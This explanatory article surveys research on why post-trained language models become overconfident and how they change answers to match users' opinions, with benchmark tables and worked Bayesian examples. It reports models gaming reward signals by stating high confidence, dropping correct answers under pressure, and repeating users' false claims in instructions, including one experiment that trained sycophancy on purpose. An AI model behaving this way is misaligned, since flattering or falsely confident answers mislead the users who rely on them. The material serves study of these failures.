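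o1 struggled much less with rare tasks than earlier models had, but this was partly a ceiling effect, since it scored near 100% on both the common and rare versions of the standard tests. When McCoy and colleagues made alphabetical sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them forwards than backwards.

In a separate cipher test, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also found higher accuracy for real English words than for nonsense words. Memorised pairs of words and their coded forms may explain part of this difference, since GPT-4o did unusually well on English words when each letter was shifted by three places.

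All these models are now old. Current ones may decode such ciphers without error, and testing whether the answer's probability still matters would then require harder tasks. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run a program for tasks like deciphering, since a program that shifts letters produces the right text however improbable it is.

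## What does fine-tuning do to a model's confidence?

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI tested both versions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was clearly less so. Across a range of exams, though, the two scored about the same, averaging 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained one. Post-training also made GPT-4 much more truthful on TruthfulQA, so the same training can improve a model's answers while making its confidence less well calibrated.

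Later studies mostly agree that fine-tuning tends to make a model more confident, whether or not it also becomes more accurate. Several methods correct much of this overconfidence, at least on questions like those used to make the correction. Some models released in 2026 are fairly well calibrated on one benchmark and badly overconfident on another.

### Six models before and after

OpenAI tested GPT-4 only once on each side of post-training, so the plots don't show which part of the process did the harm. Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat format, with markers around the user's message and the reply, and the format itself might matter. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They gave MMLU questions to six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion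 parameters. Averaged over the six, the results were:

| Set-up | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE, so most of the increase came from the training. The ECE figures count the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. Nakkiran and colleagues had found a similar decline in calibration when models answered in their own words.

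Models varied widely around the average. ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smallest Gemma 3. Each developer has its own post-training method, and the comparison can't show which part of a method made it so much more harmful to calibration than another.

### Answers shown as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then put a proposed answer in front of each post-trained model and asked how likely it was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other as part of the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, along with a smaller test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

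| Way of asking | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

A model that deferred to users would have shown the opposite pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer, since it would otherwise have given a different one. But they presented all four options in turn as the model's "own" reply, including options it would never have chosen, so in this test the label was not evidence that the answer was right.

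One prompt also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer", and this slight difference in wording could account for part of the gap. Kim and Kang found a related bias when the answers were not attributed to anyone. Their models' stated confidence was biased towards the models' own wrong answers. Some of the preference may therefore come from the answer's content rather than its label.

The finding suggests an easy fix, which is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked, and by smaller amounts on most other tests. But the models' confidence was still inconsistent. The confidence figures for the four options in each question should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between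 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

### How a reward sharpens probabilities

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training then tries to maximise

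average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the distribution that achieves the maximum:

new probability of a reply = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The title refers to Bayes' rule, which also multiplies an earlier probability by the strength of new evidence. Here the reward plays the role of the evidence. Only the differences between rewards affect the new probabilities, because Z cancels out any constant added to every reward.

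Suppose the original model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The more likely answer gets a reward 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds in its favor start at 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and training multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39. The new odds are 17.2, so the answer's probability rises to 0.945.

If the likelier answer is right 70% of the time across many such questions, the original model is perfectly calibrated on them. If fine-tuning always gives that answer the higher reward, whether or not it is right, it remains the likelier answer on every question and is still right 70% of the time. The new model's confidence, however, exceeds its accuracy by 0.245.

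The training makes sampled replies more accurate. A reply sampled from the original model is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, because the model often gives its second choice. After training, that figure rises to 0.68. Developers who want accurate replies from a system that has to give one answer therefore have good reason to sharpen its probabilities, but the sharper probabilities no longer show how uncertain the model was.

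This can happen even with an unbiased reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a reward that represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two answers, the original model also gives that answer a probability of 0.70, and β is 1. Training multiplies the two sets of odds, 2.33 × 2.33, which raises the answer's probability to 0.845, higher than the 0.70 from either source. An answer with zero probability in the original model stays at zero however many people prefer it.

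The formula describes the result of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Some developers also leave out the penalty. A weaker penalty makes the problem worse, because as β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 1.

### Rewards for sounding sure

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models score confident wording higher. They took pairs of a better and a worse reply, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2", and compared the scores. When two copies of the same reply differed only in that line, the models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even if the reply was the worse one of its pair. The models also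 scored the worse reply above the better one far more often when the worse reply was marked with high confidence and the better one with low confidence.

A language model trained on such scores can score higher just by stating higher confidence. Leng and colleagues also compared four public models, two from before this kind of training and two from after. On common-sense questions, the earlier versions stated confidence levels across much of the scale, while the later ones mostly stated levels near the top.

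Their first repair retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better reply and low confidence on the worse one. A second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score r according to the stated confidence c, which runs from 0 to 1:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (c − 0.5)

If a reply states a confidence of 0.9, it gains 0.8 when it scores 1 point above the average and loses 0.8 when it scores 1 point below. Both repairs reduced ECE compared with ordinary training, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. With Llama 3 8B, the first repair reduced ECE on school maths problems by 6.4 points. Neither repair needs answer keys, which makes them easier to apply, but without answer keys they teach the model to be confident about replies the reward model scores highly, including false answers that people prefer.

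### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

In the second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading has a similar effect. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer containing false claims.

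They think separate tests for hallucination would do little to change this, because a model that admits uncertainty would still score lower than one that guesses on all the main benchmarks. They propose changing the scoring on those benchmarks and stating the new rules in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. In general, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when confidence exceeds t.

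Under such rules, a model can show good calibration without stating a number if it abstains at the right times as t changes. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*.

Their argument explains why models guess, but it explains overconfidence less directly, since a model could guess and add that it is only 20% sure. Ordinary grading doesn't score that remark, so it neither rewards honest confidence nor punishes false confidence, and it doesn't correct any other effect training has on confidence.

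### Training on checkable answers

Developers now train models to reason by rewarding them when a program confirms the final answer to a maths or coding problem. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula above still applies, with only the source of the reward changed. This reward favours the truth, but it is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer.

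Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way and tracked its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own replies. The average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model came to give almost all its replies a probability close to 1.

Whether its calibration got worse depends on the measure. On five sets of maths problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because the higher accuracy was closer to the model's confidence. Ma and colleagues prefer a measure that counts only the confidence bins in which the model is overconfident, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their formula for it is the ECE sum with some terms left out, which can never exceed ECE, so they must have weighted it differently. AUROC, which is easier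 to interpret, fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for the token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, little better than guessing.

In an earlier experiment, accuracy did not rise enough to match the model's confidence outside the training task. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. On new questions of the same kind, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, accuracy barely moved, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. So a developer who checks calibration only on the training task may see it improve while it gets worse on other tasks.

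The effect can also differ within a single reply. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of one Qwen2.5 model on the same maths problems. The first copy learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. The second wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them (distillation). The third was trained by reinforcement learning, based on whether its answers were right. The researchers measured confidence by how sharply the probabilities concentrated on a few tokens.

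Before the model starts reasoning, this confidence score should be higher for problems it will solve. The score's average AUROC was 0.594 for the original model, 0.644 after distillation, 0.526 after imitation and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. A value well below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

The order of the models changed after the reasoning. Li and colleagues had each model solve every problem many times and took a majority vote, then repeated the vote using only the most confident tenth of the solutions. Restricting the vote raised the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the other two models' accuracy by about five points each. The exact figures are uncertain because three of the four problem sets are small ones from school competitions. Still, the confidence signal survived reinforcement learning,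 though it became useful only after the model had settled on an approach.

### Rescaling the numbers

If training merely inflates confidence, one could deflate it afterwards. Temperature scaling does this with a single number T:

rescaled probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. In a quick experiment in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but that setting T = 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways no temperature could undo.

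In the worked example, no single temperature undoes the effect of training on every probability. Training turned 0.70 into 0.945, and a temperature of 3.36 turns it back. The same reward gap turns 0.60 into 0.917 and 0.90 into 0.985, but this temperature brings them down to 0.67, which is too high, and 0.78, which is too low. These errors arise because training added a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, whereas a temperature divides that logarithm. Platt scaling, an older method, fits both a multiplier and a shift, so it could recover all three values exactly.

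Temperature scaling also can't move a yes-or-no confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied several recalibration methods to the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini on a task of rating the emotional tone of sentences. The ECE was 0.624 at first, 0.351 after temperature scaling and 0.005 after Platt scaling. The Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.251, and a constant confidence of 0.5 would give 0.25. Temperature scaling seems to have pushed every confidence to about 0.5, though only about 15% of the answers were right.

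By comparison, confidence after Platt scaling was accurate on average, but it was apparently useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.130, slightly worse than the score of about 0.127 that would have come from giving every answer a confidence of 0.15.

The general limit of rescaling is that it changes confidence scores but leaves equal scores equal. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and no rescaling can separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones. Recalibration still brought the average ECE below 0.05 on most of the study's benchmarks, but it needs questions with known answers, preferably similar to those the model will be asked later.

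### Asking the model

For a time, the simplest repair seemed to be to ask. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared stated confidence with answer probability in ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and Llama 2. They estimated the answer probability from ten samples per question. Here are ChatGPT's ECE figures:

| Confidence measure | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | TruthfulQA |
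|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Stated confidence did better, especially when the model first had to list several guesses and give each a probability. This idea came from the finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Reasoning step by step did not help. The results were similar for GPT-4 and Claude 2, but less consistent for Llama 2 and for the first Claude, which was poor at stating its confidence.

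More recent studies, however, found that stated confidence can be poorly calibrated. Kim and Kang used the prompt from Tian and colleagues on five open models and found an average ECE of 0.433 for stated confidence, compared with about 0.31 for token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training also worsened the calibration of stated confidence. Across their six models, the average ECE for stated percentages rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the chat format.

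That 0.61 is not comparable with the figures for ChatGPT, because the models had to rate all four options of every question, whereas Tian and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. Only a quarter of the options are right, so a model that assigned 90% to every option would have an ECE of 0.65.

Stated confidence and token probability are closer in Kim and Kang's comparison, and which one does better depends heavily on how the token probabilities are computed. When they were computed for the same answers after a different prompt, as described earlier, the measure with the lower ECE switched in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Tian and colleagues instead compared stated confidence with the share of ten samples that gave the same answer, and they tested larger commercial models. Their result probably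 holds for those models in 2023, but it doesn't establish that stated confidence is generally the better measure.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A more thorough repair is to make calibration part of the reward. Damani and colleagues had the model reason, answer, and then state a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward was

reward = correctness − (c − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score. (Here a check of the answer decides the reward, unlike in methods that use confidence itself as the reward.)

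Damani and colleagues prove that the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score but a reward of 0, so the model does better with any answer that has some chance of being right.

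The proof needs a penalty with an upper limit. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no limit. With it, the best expected reward is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported as such, would then earn less than a deliberately wrong one. The same is true of nearly every answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

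In the HotpotQA experiment, the new reward reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. A second model trained only to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.07, but this method requires running two large models. On the six other question sets, the new reward reduced ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is much better than the base model's 0.40 but still a large error. In maths, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

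*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, a 2026 study, compared a model's internal activations before and after calibration training. It concluded that they already contained a signal of the model's mistakes, so the model probably didn't have to learn to recognise them from scratch. Training mainly changed how the last layers turned that signal into words. Before training, most of the model's errors came with high confidence, and afterwards most came with low confidence. The model also became less confident in its correct answers.

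Ma and colleagues dispute that training a model to be calibrated leaves its accuracy intact. In their tests on the hard AIME competition problems from 2024, the combined reward lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. They attribute the drop to a conflict during training. An overconfident model can reduce its calibration error by writing fewer of the replies it is confident in, but those are also the most likely to be right. This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about the best possible model and not the training used to reach it.

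The average loss of accuracy was smaller than that example suggests. Over all five maths sets, when both models had to state their confidence, accuracy was 56.5% with the combined reward and 57.4% with the ordinary one. The ordinary model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state its confidence, so much of the remaining gap seems to come from asking for it.

Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by splitting the reward. They reward the reasoning and the answer only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for how accurately they predict that correctness. The target for the confidence also depends on how many of eight attempts at the same problem succeeded, which is less noisy than a single result. This gave 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 (0.139 with the combined reward), so the gain was mostly in accuracy. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) starts from the combined reward and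 is also meant to keep most of the accuracy. The experiments by Damani and by Ma used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and we don't yet know how the methods compare in much larger ones.

### Models released in 2026

The companies that build the leading models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them reported many test results, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI had done so for GPT-4.

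The available figures therefore come from outside benchmarks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), from July, covers several models released earlier in the year. The last column gives the Brier score that each model would have earned by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
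| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three models were fairly well calibrated, and their confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Flash-Lite would have done better by reporting the same confidence for every answer. A human tester had the lowest ECE. Claude Sonnet's calibration improved across versions, with its ECE falling from 0.169 in version 4 to 0.110 in version 4.5 and 0.096 in version 4.6.

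The same models look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists. Scale AI calculates calibration error from the confidence each model states, using a root-mean-square average that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces its figures from 18 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% and 50%, and GPT-5 Pro had 32% and 49%. Weaker models had larger calibration errors, such as 83% for Llama 4 Maverick.

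Part of this gap arises because the organisers kept questions that leading models had failed, which selects for confident mistakes. Errors in the answer key add to it. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and counted as overconfident. Even so, a model whose stated confidence is off by seven points on one benchmark can be off by more than forty on another, and users can't tell from the stated confidence which kind of question they have asked.

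## How does a user's opinion change the answer a model gives?

Models often answer a question differently when the user mentions an opinion. Some of this change can be reasonable, because people's opinions are often right. *Sycophancy* is any change beyond what the opinion justifies as evidence. Many older models gave up correct answers as soon as a user disagreed. The leading models of 2026 change their answers much less in conversation, but they still go along with many doubtful claims when the user builds them into an instruction.

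### What an opinion is worth

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.80 on a question with two possible answers, and a user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says B. The user would say B with probability 0.6 if B were true and 0.4 if A were true. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of A = (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.67

This is a probability of about 0.73, so the model should become a little less sure and still answer A.

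If the probability of A falls to 0.30 instead, the odds fall from 4 to 0.43, a factor of 9.3. That would be the right response to a user who is right 9.3 times for every mistake, or about 90% of the time. In log odds, where equally strong evidence always produces an equal shift, the justified change is 0.41 and the actual change is 2.23, so the remaining 1.8 is sycophancy.

The calculation assumes that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. A user's opinion is weaker evidence if it comes from the same sources as the model's training text.

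A user's opinion can be stronger evidence when a question has four options than when it has two. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time and their mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. They name any particular wrong option only 13% of the time, so naming B raises the odds of B against A by a factor of 4.5, compared with 1.5 when there are two options. A model that gave A a probability of 0.50 and split the rest evenly would be justified in switching to B. So a changed answer isn't always sycophantic, although most tests of sycophancy count changed answers.

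### Assistants from 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even when the user said they were really not sure. The assistants often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

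Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the data used for preference training. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a model of which reply people had chosen:

p(first reply preferred) = σ(sum of αᵢ × φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on which reply has more of feature i, αᵢ is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

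A second test used 266 misconceptions and the preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, though this may partly reflect a preference for detailed replies over short ones. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

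People also chose the agreeable reply more often as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so the replies persuaded rather than flattered them. Collecting more ratings of this kind might not remove the problem.

Preference training is probably only one cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed, but it already did both at the start. Using the same preference model to choose the best of several replies reduced some forms of sycophancy.

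### Does the model treat the opinion as evidence?

In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to seven small open models from different families, adding a line such as "I believe the right answer is B" that always named a wrong answer. On average, the models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some, such as OPT and Pythia, were older base models, so agreement doesn't require preference training. In ordinary text, a stated answer is often followed by the same answer, and a model that predicts text well could learn to repeat it.

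The 63.7% includes questions the models couldn't answer anyway, and a model that guessed at random would agree 25% of the time. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids this by counting only questions that a model answers correctly, even when the options swap places. But it counts a question as flipped if any of the wrong opinions changes the model's answer, which raises the rate.

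Wang and colleagues had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, and each model's rate of agreement with the user varied by at most 4.4 percentage points. If a beginner is right on 40% of four-option questions and an expert on 90%, a beginner's opinion should double the odds that the answer is right, and an expert's should multiply them by 27. But changing "I believe" to "they believe" reduced agreement by 13.6 points on average, though the expertise was the same. These models seem to have responded more to the form of the statement than to its value as evidence.

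Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used a similar contrast to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in some country would accept a certain behaviour. They asked once with no opinion, once with the opinion of a named third person, and once with the same opinion as the user's own. The table shows the average changes in log odds:

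| Model | Third person's opinion | Further change when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

The effects in the last column would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.52 for Claude Haiku and to 0.76 for the smallest Llama. GPT-4o mini's total shift was about the same size as Mistral's larger user effect alone, but most of it came from including an opinion in the prompt, no matter whose.

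The comparison needs no answer key, so it works for moral questions too. But it assumes that the user and the third person are equally reliable, and it misses a model that defers too much to everyone. This second limitation matters for the fix Atwell and colleagues tried, which moved much of the deference from the user to other people. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama on its most consistent probability estimates, and the user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The total shift therefore fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When they sampled each estimate five times, the total rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

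A model that reconsiders its answer should abandon wrong answers more often than correct ones, which can be checked when the right answer is known. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested this with questions about the value of a counter after several rounds of a simple program. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. Under pressure, it changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no recalculation. The same model has the smallest user effect in the table above, so a low score on one kind of task does not guarantee resistance to pressure on another.

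### Do the probabilities move, or only the words?

A model might agree with a false claim while still giving the correct answer a high probability. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) checked this by measuring the token probabilities of the answer letters. The study gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician confident that option B was correct.

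| Model | Gave the claimed answer | Switched to it | Change in probability of right answer | Change in probability of claimed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94.0% | 76.3% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 70.7% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 7.4% | not available | not available |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 3.8% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.9% | not available | not available |

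The second column leaves out questions on which the model chose the claimed answer even without the claim. For GPT-5, these were 35 of the 47 cases, so the expert's claim changed the model's answer to the false one only 12 times.

When GPT-4 switched to a false answer, its probabilities changed too. Its average confidence in the false answers it adopted was 94.8%, compared with 86.9% in its correct answers. Some of this change could have been reasonable. If a real expert is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, a model that assigns its own answer a probability of 0.80 should switch to the expert's. But every claim in the test was false, so the results don't show whether a model that switches defers only to reliable experts or to anyone, or whether a model that keeps its answer has good reason to or would reject any correction.

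Wang and colleagues computed which answer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would give if it stopped at each layer. The answers' scores were similar with and without the user's opinion through the first ten layers. They separated at around layers 16 to 19, where the model increasingly preferred the correct answer when the question came without an opinion, but not when it came with one. So the opinion seems to have prevented the correct answer from gaining a lead, rather than only changing the wording at the end.

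To test for cause and effect, the researchers copied internal activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and agreement fell by 36%. Copying in the other direction produced agreement. However, they did this at layer 32, the model's last, where replacing the activations is close to replacing the answer. The experiment therefore adds little evidence about where the shift begins.

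Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to be sycophantic makes its confidence less reliable on ordinary questions, where no user has offered a view. Sahoo rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 questions without planted answers, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103. This increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse described in the title.

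This test doesn't rule out a larger effect either. The training was short, and before it, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled replies. After a standard recalibration, the sycophantic model's expected calibration error was 0.042, lower than the original model's 0.060. A stronger test would confirm that the model had become sycophantic, then measure its calibration with and without a user's opinion.

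### Models from 2026

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured the shift in the language people actually read. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 factual claims, ranging from sceptical to convinced, and filtered out prompts that offered new evidence. Two other models then estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

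log odds expressed by the reply = a + b × log odds expressed by the user

The score is the average of b, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the reply doesn't follow the user's view at all. These are results for leading models as of August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
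| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

The sceptical prompts expressed an average belief of 0.19 and the convinced ones 0.78. On an evenly balanced claim, that difference would move a reply from about 0.41 to 0.59 with a score of 28, and from 0.28 to 0.72 with a score of 70.

In the second column, the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where it clearly mattered whether the claim was true, which excluded requests such as debating points, where the user doesn't need a correction. One prompt asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. All 18 models in the study had higher scores for instructions than for conversation.

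The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. Replacing the judging models barely changed the order, but every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on the prompts written by one model than on those written by another. A low score isn't always a good sign, because a model that never changed its answer would score 0 even if it ignored good evidence. Since the method uses only the text of replies, it can't show whether the models' token probabilities are equally steady.

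### Over a longer conversation

A model's confidence might also drift when the user expresses no opinion, because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues. The previous section described a bias of this kind towards answers presented as the model's own. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models to elaborate on their answers over five turns, using neutral requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?"

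Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 0.032 on average, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not change significantly. Nearly all the change came from open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer, and confidence on factual questions stayed near its maximum. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a large shift on factual questions, but with only 15 questions per model in this condition, it is too small to rule one out.

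The user's confidence can change as well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. If the user takes them for a fair sample, each example seems to confirm the hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths prove that the probability given to each hypothesis, averaged over many such users, does not change. Individual users become more certain without the group getting any closer to the truth.

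In one experiment, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three must be even. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" learns nothing from seeing 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, but 2, 8, 14 shows that the guess is wrong. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

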